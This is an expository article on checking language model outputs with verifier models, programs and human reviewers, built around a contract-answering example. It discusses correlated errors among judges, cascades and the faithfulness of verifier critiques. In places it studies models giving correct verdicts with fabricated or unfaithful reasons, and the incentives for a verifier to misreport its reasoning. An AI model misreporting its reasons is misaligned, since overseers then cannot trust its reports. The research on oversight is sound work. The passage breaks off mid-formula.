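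One of the model families provides some evidence about distillation, though the study wasn't designed to test it. The DeepSeek models were presumably smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, since DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and the largest model in the study has 72 billion. They gained less from checking each other than from checking other families, as one would expect if they had inherited errors from the same teacher. But they had been trained to solve problems rather than judge answers, and the study didn't separate the teacher's influence from other similarities among them.

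Apart from any bias, self-checking may help so little partly because a model that checks its work while solving a problem has already removed the errors it can recognise. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The medical image study *Verification Mirage*, however, did find bias after adjusting for general leniency. Its models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average. When asked to solve a question again with the first answer hidden, the model repeated the same error, or made a compatible one, in 79.0% of cases, so seeing the first answer was mostly not the cause of its mistake.

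A narrower question worked better. The model solved the problem again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers disagreed, it identified a detail in the image that would show which was right, then looked for that detail without being shown either answer. What it found determined the verdict. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but it also rejected 12.1% of the correct answers it had accepted.

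The contract verifier could do something similar by asking "Does any later document change clause 12?" without mentioning thirty or sixty days. If the medical rates applied to the company's first model, the check would catch about 96 of the 400 wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and flag about 1,035 correct ones. Sending all of them to the lawyer would cost about $22,600 and prevent about $38,000 of harm. With the better model, the check would catch only about 39 errors and flag about 1,115 correct answers, so the lawyer's review would cost $23,100 and prevent less than $16,000 of harm.

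### Cheap classifiers and expensive judges

A verifier that works differently from the model it checks might make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this with "decision models", which choose among a fixed set of answers and return probabilities without writing any text. They compared Jev, the cheap verifier from the earlier claim-checking study, with three language models that write explanations: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All four graded essays, dialogues, chatbot replies and exam answers against written criteria, with human judgments as ground truth.

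Jev made 5,003 judgments for about six cents. The language models cost 29 to 325 times as much, or about $2 to $20. Jev was compared with three judges on each of nine datasets. In those 27 comparisons, it was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. The difference was reliably within five percentage points in another eight, and the other 11 were inconclusive. Jev can therefore often replace a language model at much lower cost, although an inconclusive comparison doesn't show that two judges are equally good.

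Despite the difference in design, the judges made many of the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have matched. That baseline is high because it accounts for each judge's general tendencies, such as grading more harshly than people do.

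Some of Jev's confident errors may not be real errors. In the datasets with several human raters per item, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The raters may also have followed conventions that were not in the written criteria, in which case every judge would have lacked the same information. These explanations are less likely to apply to a question with a definite answer, such as how long a notice period is.

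It is also unclear from this result whether Jev inherited the shared errors from language models or developed them independently, because its developer, TypeSafe, hasn't disclosed the training data. The training code for a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as one of the three judges, for some of the data, but Perplexity hasn't disclosed how much. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

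Shared errors limit what a cascade can achieve, where a cascade is a cheap judge that escalates its uncertain verdicts to a more expensive one. The cascade and the expensive judge differ only on the verdicts that the cheap judge keeps, so:

*gain over the expensive judge* = *share kept where only the cheap judge is right* − *share kept where only the expensive judge is right*

If the two judges are usually wrong together, the first of these shares is small. On each of the seven datasets where most criteria used graded scales, the best cascade with Jev had at most 14 such verdicts.

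Rao and Callison-Burch compared each cascade with the best single judge on that dataset. No cascade that started with Jev and used one of these lower-priced language models gained more than 2.7 percentage points, even when they chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. This includes runs with more reasoning effort or different instructions. When they chose the threshold on half the data and tested it on the other half, cascades in the main runs did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine datasets. But on seven datasets, a cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost.

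For the contract company, this weakens the case for sending doubtful answers to another language model. On the datasets with graded scales, the language models were most likely to repeat Jev's errors when Jev was most confident, and a cascade never passes those errors to the second model. They wouldn't reach a lawyer either if the company sent only doubtful answers for review, which is another reason to audit some of the accepted answers.

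### Separating the two causes

These studies do not establish how much of a distilled verifier's tendency to accept errors comes from its teacher. A direct test would be to train three copies of the same small model, one on the checked model's reasoning, one on reasoning from a model in another family on the same questions, and one on ground truth. Each copy would then judge real errors made by the checked model and by the model from the other family.

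If inheritance is the main problem, the first copy should accept more of the checked model's errors than the second does, and the second should accept more of the other model's errors. Both sets of errors need testing because a more lenient copy would accept more of both. If the first two copies accept the same errors and the third rejects them, the two teachers probably both miss those errors, and switching from one to the other won't fix the problem. All three copies may accept an error because of something the small model learned in its original training, or because it is too weak to recognise the error.

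None of the studies described here makes this comparison. Kuai and colleagues cite a related result in which judges favoured the outputs of models that had learned from those judges. A distilled verifier may instead be judging the model it learned from.

The company could run a small version of the test with the hundred or so errors it has already collected. Because both verifiers judge the same errors, only the errors they disagree on help to compare them. If the first accepts 20 errors that the second rejects, and the second accepts five that the first rejects, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The company should train each version more than once, since two training runs on the same data can produce verifiers that miss different errors.

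Testing the candidate teachers before training anything takes less work. The company can ask each one to judge those hundred wrong answers, along with a sample of correct ones. If the checked model accepts 70 of its own errors and a model from another family accepts 40, the second is probably the better teacher, as long as it doesn't reject many more correct answers. The errors that both accept should go to the lawyer, because neither teacher can critique them correctly.

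## Adding further checks that fail differently

Even with a well-chosen teacher, the contract verifier will accept some wrong answers. The company could add a second check and release an answer only if both accept it. Suppose the second check also accepts 40% of wrong answers. If its mistakes were independent of the verifier's, it would accept only 160 of the 400 errors the verifier let through. A third independent check with the same acceptance rate would leave 64, and a fifth about 10.

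In practice, the second check will usually catch far fewer. The verifier has already removed the easy-to-spot errors from the checked model's 1,000, so the 400 that reach the second check are harder to spot than average.

### What a second check catches

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* models this by giving each wrong answer its own chance of passing a check. Suppose 500 of the company's errors are careless slips, each with a 10% chance, and 500 are overlooked amendments, each with a 70% chance. The first check accepts 50 slips and 350 overlooked amendments, which is 40% of the errors, as before. The second accepts 5 slips and 245 overlooked amendments, leaving 250 errors instead of the 160 that would remain if every error had a 40% chance. After five checks, 84 errors remain instead of 10, and almost all are overlooked amendments.

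The general formula for the share of released answers that are correct is:

*reliability after k checks* = *p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *m*<sub>*k*</sub>]

Here *p* is the share of answers that were correct before any checking, and *m*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of wrong answers that get past all *k* checks. If *α* is a wrong answer's chance of getting past one check, *m*<sub>*k*</sub> is the average of *α*<sup>*k*</sup> over all wrong answers. For now, we assume that no check rejects a correct answer.

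The result depends on how much *α* varies from one error to another. The paper measures this with *ρ*, the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer. At 0, the two verdicts are independent, and at 1 they are always the same. If each check has a false-acceptance rate of *f*, then:

*share of the first check's misses that the second also misses* = *f* + *ρ*(1 − *f*)

With a false-acceptance rate of 40% and a correlation of 0.3, the second check misses 58% of the errors that reach it. It catches 168 of the company's 400 errors, compared with 240 if the checks were independent.

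Calculating the effect of more checks requires assuming how *α* is spread across the errors. The paper mostly uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The table shows the paper's main example, in which half the answers are correct, each check accepts 30% of wrong answers, and the correlation is 0.3. The last column, calculated from the same assumptions, gives the share of remaining errors that the latest check misses.

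| Checks | Reliability if independent | Reliability at a correlation of 0.3 | Errors the latest check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

Someone who assumed independence would expect about 2 wrong answers in every 1,000 released after five checks. There would actually be about 47.

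The paper tests its method only on simulated verdicts. The tests show that the method can recover a correlation built into the simulation, but not that real verifiers follow a beta distribution. Some real evidence for the selection effect comes from face recognition. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports that the stricter the software's matching threshold, the harder it was for people reviewing pairs of faces to spot its false matches. A lawyer reviewing answers that several checks have accepted may also find the remaining errors harder to spot.

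Software engineers had a similar problem decades ago when they tried to make systems more reliable by having separate teams write the same program. As *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts, Eckhardt and Lee showed that engineers could not assume the versions would fail independently. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way, and later work traced many shared failures to gaps and ambiguities in the specification. An ambiguous question could affect the contract company's checks in the same way. If "how much notice" could refer to ending the agreement or to changing prices, every check might accept an answer to the wrong question, and rewording the question would help more than adding another check.

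### When more checks stop helping

Some errors may get past a check every time. If these make up a share *u* of the wrong answers, they set a ceiling:

*highest possible reliability* = *p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)*u*]

If 200 of the company's 1,000 errors are of this kind, reliability can't exceed 97.8% (0.9 ÷ 0.92), however many times the company repeats the check.

Checks also reject correct answers, so adding more can eventually make the accepted answers less reliable. In a second example from the paper, half the answers are correct, and each check accepts on average 67% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 69.0% after one check to 78.7% after five, then falls to 62.3% after 20. It falls because wrong answers that nearly always pass are more common in this example than correct ones that do. Even at the peak, the checks have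 together rejected about 82% of the correct answers.

The contract verifier rejects 5% of correct answers, but five such checks would together reject about 23% if their false rejections were independent. Checks that fail independently catch more wrong answers but also reject more correct ones, so the ideal pair would miss different errors and wrongly reject the same correct answers.

### Estimating the correlation

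Running the verifier twice on each of the checked model's known errors is enough to estimate the correlation:

*ρ* = (*m*<sub>2</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>) ÷ [*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

Here *m*<sub>1</sub> is the share of all verdicts that are acceptances, and *m*<sub>2</sub> is the share of errors that the verifier accepts both times. Suppose the company runs the verifier twice on each of its 100 test errors. If 40% of the verdicts are acceptances and the verifier accepts 28 errors both times, the correlation is (0.28 − 0.16) ÷ 0.24, or 0.5. With 100 errors, this estimate could easily be off by 0.17 in either direction. The verifier's output must also be somewhat random, since otherwise both runs give the same verdict and the second adds no information.

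The ceiling is much harder to estimate. An error that gets past the verifier 97% of the time will pass five checks in a row 86% of the time, so it is hard to tell from one that always passes after only five runs. In the paper's simulations, 50 runs per error were enough to tell the two kinds apart.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to the same question. The correlation was close to zero where the verifier only had to tidy up formatting, such as degree signs, but between 0.38 and 0.69 where it had to interpret fractions, intervals and other structured answers. This matters most for retrying after a rejection, because the verifier is likely to repeat its mistake on the next answer to the same question.

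### How many judges a panel is worth

Researchers often express such correlations as an effective number of judges:

*effective number* = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges choose the better of two responses to a prompt. The judges were five small open models, each used with two sets of instructions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The 3.5 figure describes how precisely the votes measure an average error rate. Hossain and colleagues point out that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

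In the same study, choosing judges for independence alone would have meant picking the less accurate of two groups. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different developers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Five small open models were equivalent to 2.8 independent judges, but their majority vote was right only 70.5% of the time.

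The errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07, partly because the models differ in accuracy. The small models were wrong about three times as often, so most of their errors had to fall on items that the leading models got right. Even if the small models had repeated every one of the leading models' errors, the correlation couldn't have been much above 0.5.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost every time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the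 gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The ground truth was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

The average correlation between pairs of checks doesn't determine how many errors get past every check. Suppose three checks each accept 50 of 100 errors, and any two of them accept 25 errors in common, as expected if the checks were independent. The number of errors that all three accept could still be as low as 0 or as high as 25.

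*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models were wrong on 5.2% of 330 competition mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% that their pairwise correlations predicted. No vote or choice among the models' answers could have been right on those problems. But there were only 17 of them, and a program graded the answers, so a few wrong answer keys or formatting problems would change the result considerably. For the contract company, the lesson is to count the test errors that all its checks miss.

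### A second model as reviewer

If repeating a check adds little, checking with a different model might add more. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (computer code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts). Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Reviewers saw the finished work but not the conversation that produced it.

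One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). Of the 85, both models found 35, Claude alone found 21, and GPT-5.4 alone found 29. If the models had missed errors independently, with the same individual results, they would have found about 96 together, so they still tended somewhat to miss the same errors.

The gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability more than from its being a different model. GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the 29 pieces of work with results for both pairs, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight reviewer from another developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. On Song's F1 measure, which also counts false alarms, Gemini scored 24.0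 or 27.0, depending on whether it saw the original request, and Claude scored 28.6.

This last result is discouraging for a small verifier, but Gemini had no training for the task. Scores also depended on the type of work. Claude scored best on code, but every reviewer from another developer beat it on tutorials.

Song lists several reasons to treat the data with caution:

- The records of Claude's reviews are transcriptions without the raw output. Song excluded one set of self-reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.
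- Claude's three sets of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors. The main comparison used the best set, so the second Claude review in it had found at most 37 errors, far fewer than GPT-5.4. Across all the sets, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%.
- A program matched findings to planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. A finding on the right line could count even if it described a different problem.
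- The work was in Korean, but in the main comparison 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, which may have cost them matches.
- GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that can read files, and no record shows which folder it had access to.

To get the extra errors, a person would also have had to read many findings that matched no planted error. Only about 30% of each model's findings did match one, though some of the rest may have been real faults that nobody had planted.

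### Why a different family may not be enough

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a less correlated second model can leave the number of missed errors almost unchanged. They define *false agreement* as two models both accepting the same false claim. Its rate is:

*false agreement* = *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* × √[*f*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>)] × √[*f*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *f*<sub>2</sub>)]

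The first term is the share of false claims that both models would accept by chance, given their false-acceptance rates *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But most of that reduction is lost if the less correlated model accepts 25% of false claims instead of 20%, because the overlap then rises to 9.5%.

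They found something close to this with 15 open models from five families, on five sets of claims. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its hidden states. With the first, pairs from different families had a lower correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36) and less false agreement (8.9% compared with 9.8%). With the second, the correlation was also lower (0.35 compared with 0.42), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%). False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair is much more informative than knowing the models' families.

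The models judged fixed claims that none of them had written. A verifier that judges another model's answers may also favour reasoning like its own. If so, an unrelated verifier could help more than these figures suggest.

### Finding the errors that both models accept

Gorbett and colleagues also looked for ways to detect false agreement without ground truth. One is to ask a model about a claim and its opposite, such as "thirty days' notice is enough" and "thirty days' notice is not enough". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, so their rate of false agreement is at least the proportion of such cases. But a model that has overlooked the amendment will consistently accept the first claim and reject the second, which the test can't distinguish from a correct verdict.

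For the errors that remain, they trained a *false-agreement detector*, which reads both models' hidden states and ranks the claims that both accept by how likely each is to be false. On data like its training data, it ranked a shared error above a correctly accepted claim 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On new datasets this fell to between 64% and 66%, and in some cases the ranking was worse than guessing.

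Reading one model's hidden states worked as well as reading both. This helps the contract company, which can't read the checked model's hidden states but can read those of a verifier running on its own computers. A classifier trained simply to tell true claims from false ones did better, at 90%, so the company might gain more from a better verifier than from a special detector.

A simpler score ranks the accepted claims by how close either classifier came to rejecting them. It needs no labels beyond those used to train the classifiers. Of the 10% of accepted claims it ranked as most doubtful, 23.2% were false, compared with 10.2% of all accepted claims. If the company got the same proportional improvement, a lawyer who reviewed the most doubtful tenth of the 8,950 accepted answers would find about 91 errors, compared with about 40 in a random tenth. At $20 per review and $400 per error, the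 review would cost $17,900 and prevent about $36,400 of harm. Reviewing a random tenth would prevent only about $16,000 of harm, which is less than the review would cost.

### Calculators, programs and searches

A program that does the arithmetic has none of a language model's habits. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, built a claim checker that works while the model is still writing:

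1. The checker finds each completed equation in the model's text.
2. Ordinary algebra software calculates both sides, substituting sample numbers for any unknowns. This takes about 25 thousandths of a second on an ordinary processor, and the model keeps writing in the meantime.
3. If the two sides differ, the system deletes whatever the model wrote after that step and adds a note that the line is wrong, with the two values.
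4. The model continues from the note, and has to find the correction itself.

The corrections raised accuracy on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems from 62.4% to 68.0% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, from 45.2% to 48.2% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for a small Qwen3 model. They made the answers only 6% to 7% longer. When the models worked without corrections, the checker would have found a faulty equation in 22% to 72% of their wrong answers, depending on the model. The models solved 21% to 51% of those problems once they received corrections.

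The same checker would make a poor verifier of finished answers. It intervened in 53% of the larger Qwen3 model's answers, but only about 38% of that model's answers were wrong without it. Even if it flagged 72% of the wrong answers, it must also have flagged roughly 40% of the correct ones, either because the model later fixed its own mistake or because the checker flagged an equation that was true only under the problem's assumptions. A false alarm matters little when the model only has to redo a step, but it costs the contract company $20 when it sends an answer to the lawyer.

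The checker also reads only the equation, so it can't detect a misreading or a correct calculation from a false premise. It would confirm that 1 March plus thirty days is 31 March, even though the period should be sixty days. It has to interrupt the model and edit its text, which many APIs don't allow. The company could still run a program on the finished text, as in the code check by Kang and colleagues or the small Python tests by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka.

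Programs work best as checks when they can read the facts directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways to check whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. A program that read the application's actual state agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language model that looked at screenshots and a record of the agent's actions agreed on 95.

A program that has to interpret language makes mistakes, but they differ from a language model's, which makes a second check worth adding. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle phone calls, a program misread spoken postal codes and confused the number of instalments with the length of a loan. The language models that checked the same calls overlooked a clause and once gave a verdict that contradicted the evidence they had quoted.

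A very precise check can still add little if it catches few errors or if the first check already catches them. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes a system that tests whether a mathematical statement written for the proof checker Lean matches the original in ordinary language. Flags based on evidence from Lean were right about 95% of the time, but they covered only 47 of about 1,500 statements, and a language model had already flagged 40 of those. Giving Lean's evidence priority over the model's verdict changed seven verdicts, five of them for the better, and raised accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%.

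A program can also repeat the checked model's error if it relies on evidence that the model produced. In one case in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a verifier checked a ranking against output that the model had recorded while working. That output contained the mistake, so the verifier gave the wrong answer a score of 0.9998.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains that a judge limited to the text it receives can't supply a decisive fact that the text leaves out, however well it reasons. Fetching new evidence avoids this problem. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) add a web search to a judge of factual answers. The judge first relies on its own knowledge. If it is too uncertain, the system searches the web using the question and asks the judge again. If the judge is still too uncertain, the case goes to a person. The system uses labelled examples to set the two uncertainty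 thresholds, with the aim of keeping the share of wrong verdicts among the accepted ones below a chosen limit. With a limit of 20%, a Qwen3 judge with 14 billion parameters settled about 45% of one set of trivia questions without a search.

This order saves searches, but confident errors never reach the second stage, as in any cascade. The company should therefore search for amendments on every question, and base the search on the question so that the checked model's answer doesn't influence it.

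### The order in which to add checks

The value of a further check depends on how many errors it catches among the answers that the existing checks accept, and on how many correct ones it rejects. Its accuracy on all answers is a poor guide to either. For the contract company, a review costs $20 and an error costs $400, so a further check saves money if more than 5% of the answers it newly flags are wrong. About 4.5% of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong, so a check that flagged them at random would fall just short, but one that did moderately better than chance would save money.

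On that basis, a sensible order would be:

1. **Programs that compare the answer with the company's own records.** They could list every amendment to the contract and recalculate any dates. *HALLMARK* puts the cost of rule-based citation checks at about a hundredth of the cost of checks by language models.
2. **The distilled verifier**, with the full contract or the results of its own search.
3. **A question that doesn't reveal the answer**, such as whether any later document changes the clause. This addresses overlooked amendments directly, whereas a second run of the verifier would mostly overlook them again.
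4. **A model from another family**, if tests show that it catches errors that the earlier checks accept. It should be at least as capable as the verifier.
5. **The lawyer**, who reviews the rejected answers, the most doubtful accepted ones and a small random sample of the rest.

If an answer has to pass every automatic check, the same answers get through whatever order the checks run in. The order affects only the amount of computation, because later checks have fewer answers left to process.

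Each added check is harder to test than the one before. Of the company's 100 test errors, only 40 get past the verifier, and perhaps 20 of those would get past the next check. With 20 errors, the company could detect only very large differences between candidates for a third check. Finding 100 errors that get past both checks would take about 500 errors, which means labelling about 5,000 answers at a cost of $100,000. The company can collect some of these errors more cheaply by saving every error that the lawyer finds among the accepted answers.

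## What the verifier's explanations tell a human reader

When a rejected answer reaches the lawyer, the verifier's critique comes with it. Suppose the critique reads, "The answer overlooks the amendment, which changes the notice period from thirty days to sixty." The lawyer might draw three conclusions from that sentence:

- The answer is wrong.
- The verifier rejected the answer because of the amendment.
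- The checked model gave the answer because it overlooked the amendment.

The critique is most useful for deciding whether the answer is wrong, because it cites an amendment the lawyer can look up. If the amendment is in the file and changes the period to sixty days, the answer is wrong, regardless of how the verifier produced the critique.

The amendment mentioned in the critique may not have caused the rejection. The verifier learned to write critiques by imitating its teacher's, and it may mention amendments whenever it rejects an answer about notice. Something else in the text, such as an unusually short answer, could have caused the rejection. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) calls an explanation "internally" faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and "externally" faithful if a correct explanation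 is a good sign of a correct output. A critique can be externally faithful without being internally faithful.

The verifier had access only to text, so anything its critique says about why the checked model made the error is a guess. If the checked model read the amendment but applied it to a different supplier, a reminder to look for amendments wouldn't help.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

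A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a sound critique. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) tested this on software security in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, giving four models 64 pairs of functions from real programs. One function in each pair had a use-after-free flaw, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, and the other was the repaired version. Two security experts then checked whether each model got the verdict and the kind of flaw right, whether any outside facts it cited were true, and whether its reasoning rested on the code it had received.

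GPT-5.5 got 60% of its verdicts right, where guessing would get 50%. Its results imply that it flagged about 69% of the flawed functions, but it named the right kind of flaw in only 16%. So in roughly three-quarters of its correct "vulnerable" verdicts, the explanation didn't identify the known flaw. Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of the analyses contained claims that nobody could check against the code provided. Only Claude Sonnet 5 often cited outside facts, and 61% of them were wrong.

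The paper's detailed results don't support the statement in its abstract that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The closest figure in those results is the 61% for Claude Sonnet 5, which is a share of cited facts, not of correct verdicts.

Wrong reasons can do practical harm even when the verdict is right. In the paper's example, a model correctly reports a use-after-free but places it on the wrong line because it trusts an outdated comment in the code. An engineer who relied on the explanation would repair the wrong line. A contract verifier could correctly reject "thirty days" as the notice period, but only because it mistook a 45-day payment deadline for that period. A hurried lawyer might then change the answer to 45 days, which is also wrong.

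Luck probably accounts for many of these cases. A model that reliably answers 20 out of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses on the other 80 will get about 60 right, 40 of them by chance. There is no reason to expect good reasoning behind those 40. By the same calculation, a verifier with a *J* of 0.55, like the contract company's, would get about 29% of its correct verdicts by luck on an even mix of right and wrong answers. A better verifier should therefore produce sounder critiques, but some of its correct verdicts will still come with bad ones.

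Hu and colleagues also built VERA, a system that makes a model fill in a form instead of explaining itself freely. The form lists the relevant variables, each operation on them, the state of the memory afterwards, and the verdict. Programs do most of the checking, for instance by confirming that each listed operation exists in the code. Across six models, the models left out or invented variables or operations, or gave them the wrong starting state, about as often when the verdict was right (51% of cases) as when it was wrong (48%). Some of these errors may have occurred because the form is hard to fill in.

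A language model that judged ordinary written explanations found no error in 86.8% of the cases where VERA found one. That figure is hard to interpret, because the two systems checked different texts and the comparison treated VERA's findings as correct. Still, explanations are much easier to check in some ways when the verifier fills in a form. The contract verifier could enter the clause it relied on, the latest amendment, the notice period in each, and its verdict. A program could then confirm that both passages exist and that the verdict follows from the two periods.

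### What readers notice

A lawyer who reads a flawed critique may not notice the flaw, especially if it is an omission. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgment that a model had made about a picture and a short text, along with the model's reasoning. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had left out an important step, added a contradiction, or inserted an invented detail. Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the judgment, and whether they would trust the system to make similar ones.

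The table treats the participants as verifiers of the reasoning. *J* is the share who reported an error when there was one, minus the 15.5% who reported an error in sound reasoning.

| Error in the explanation | Participants who reported an error | *J* |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.24 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 0.54 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 0.51 |

People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Trust was only 1.99 among those who noticed an error. Trust was also closely correlated with agreement, so a reader who already agrees with the verdict may not examine the reasons carefully.

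Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. They reported errors 40.5% of the time when the explanation used phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 50.4% when it used words such as "might". These averages seem to include sound explanations, so part of the difference may be fewer false alarms. The company could still remove confident phrases from critiques before the lawyer reads them, which would take almost no effort.

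Six models, like the human readers, were worse at detecting missing steps (30% to 68%) than contradictions (70% to 94%). The wording of the prompt made a large difference. With a general request to find errors, a model caught 31% of the missing steps and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound explanations. Listing the three kinds of error in the prompt raised the share caught to 79% with no more false alarms. With a prompt aimed only at missing steps, the model caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

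Park and colleagues didn't test such instructions on people. Their participants were paid online workers judging moral questions, and some may have thought the missing steps too obvious to mention. A lawyer reading about contracts could do better. But the answer "thirty days" is wrong because it leaves something out, and so is a critique that approves it by citing clause 12. It is therefore probably safer to rely on a critique that rejects an answer, since it points to a specific passage, than on one that accepts an answer.

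Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* that the best test of an explanation is whether it improves what people achieve in real use, not whether they like it. They cite a review in which the benefit ranged from none to large. The company could test whether critiques help its own lawyer by having the lawyer review half of the flagged answers with critiques and half without, while a second lawyer checks the results. If critiques shortened the average review by a quarter without causing more mistakes, they would save about $5,250 of the $21,000 cost of reviewing the first model's 1,050 flagged answers.

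### Short quotations

The verifier could instead quote the passages that support its verdict. A quotation takes less time to check than a page of argument. Elbakian and Carton illustrate the advantage with an invented comment that uses a swear word to praise a barbecue. A moderation model removes the comment and explains that the word is a personal attack, which sounds plausible to someone who hasn't seen the comment. Anyone who reads the quoted sentence can see that the explanation is wrong.

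Researchers tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on five sets of documents in which people had marked the relevant evidence. The models usually quoted accurately, but on long scientific articles GPT-4 returned no valid quotation 40% of the time and Gemini 25% of the time. Contracts can be long too, so the company should measure how often its much smaller verifier fails to quote correctly.

Wrong verdicts often came with wrong quotations. When GPT-4 judged scientific claims correctly, its quotations matched the human-marked evidence with an F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.11 when it judged them incorrectly. Part of this link is automatic, because if a document contains no evidence about a claim, a model that quotes something in support of a verdict gets both the quotation and the verdict wrong. On health questions the link was weak (an F1 of 0.37 for correct verdicts and 0.29 for incorrect ones), so good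 quotations don't always indicate a correct verdict.

A quotation also can't show that nothing is missing. Clause 12 does say thirty days, but an amendment may have changed that. The verifier could be required to quote both the clause and the most recent amendment, or state that there is no amendment, before accepting an answer. For most reviews, two short quotations and a sentence explaining how they fit together would probably help the lawyer more than a long critique. A longer critique is worth reading when the dispute is about interpretation, such as whether the amendment covers this supplier.

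### Testing a reason by changing the contract

Quotations don't show why the verifier reached its verdict, but the company can test the reason it gave by removing the amendment and having it check the same answer again. If the verifier rejected "thirty days" because of the amendment, it should now accept that answer. If it still rejects the answer, the reason in its critique was wrong or incomplete.

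Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, turn this idea into a measurement. They divide the input into factors, such as the paragraphs of a document, and replace one factor at a time. A factor's influence is the share of replacements that change the model's output. In one example, a model chooses between two job candidates. Changing a candidate's race and sex leaves the choice the same, but removing the punctuality requirement reverses it. This shows that punctuality influenced the choice, rather than race or sex, whatever reasons the model gave.

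It might seem efficient to test only the factors that the critique mentions, but this would miss a hidden reason, such as the length of the answer. It would also create a bad incentive if the company trained the verifier to report its reasons accurately. Suppose the verifier reports an influence of *p* for a factor whose true influence is *Δ*, and the company estimates *Δ* from *n* replacements. With a penalty equal to the squared difference between the report and the estimate:

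*expected penalty* = *chance of a test* × [(*p* − *Δ*)<sup>2</sup> + *Δ*(1 − *Δ*) ÷ *n*]

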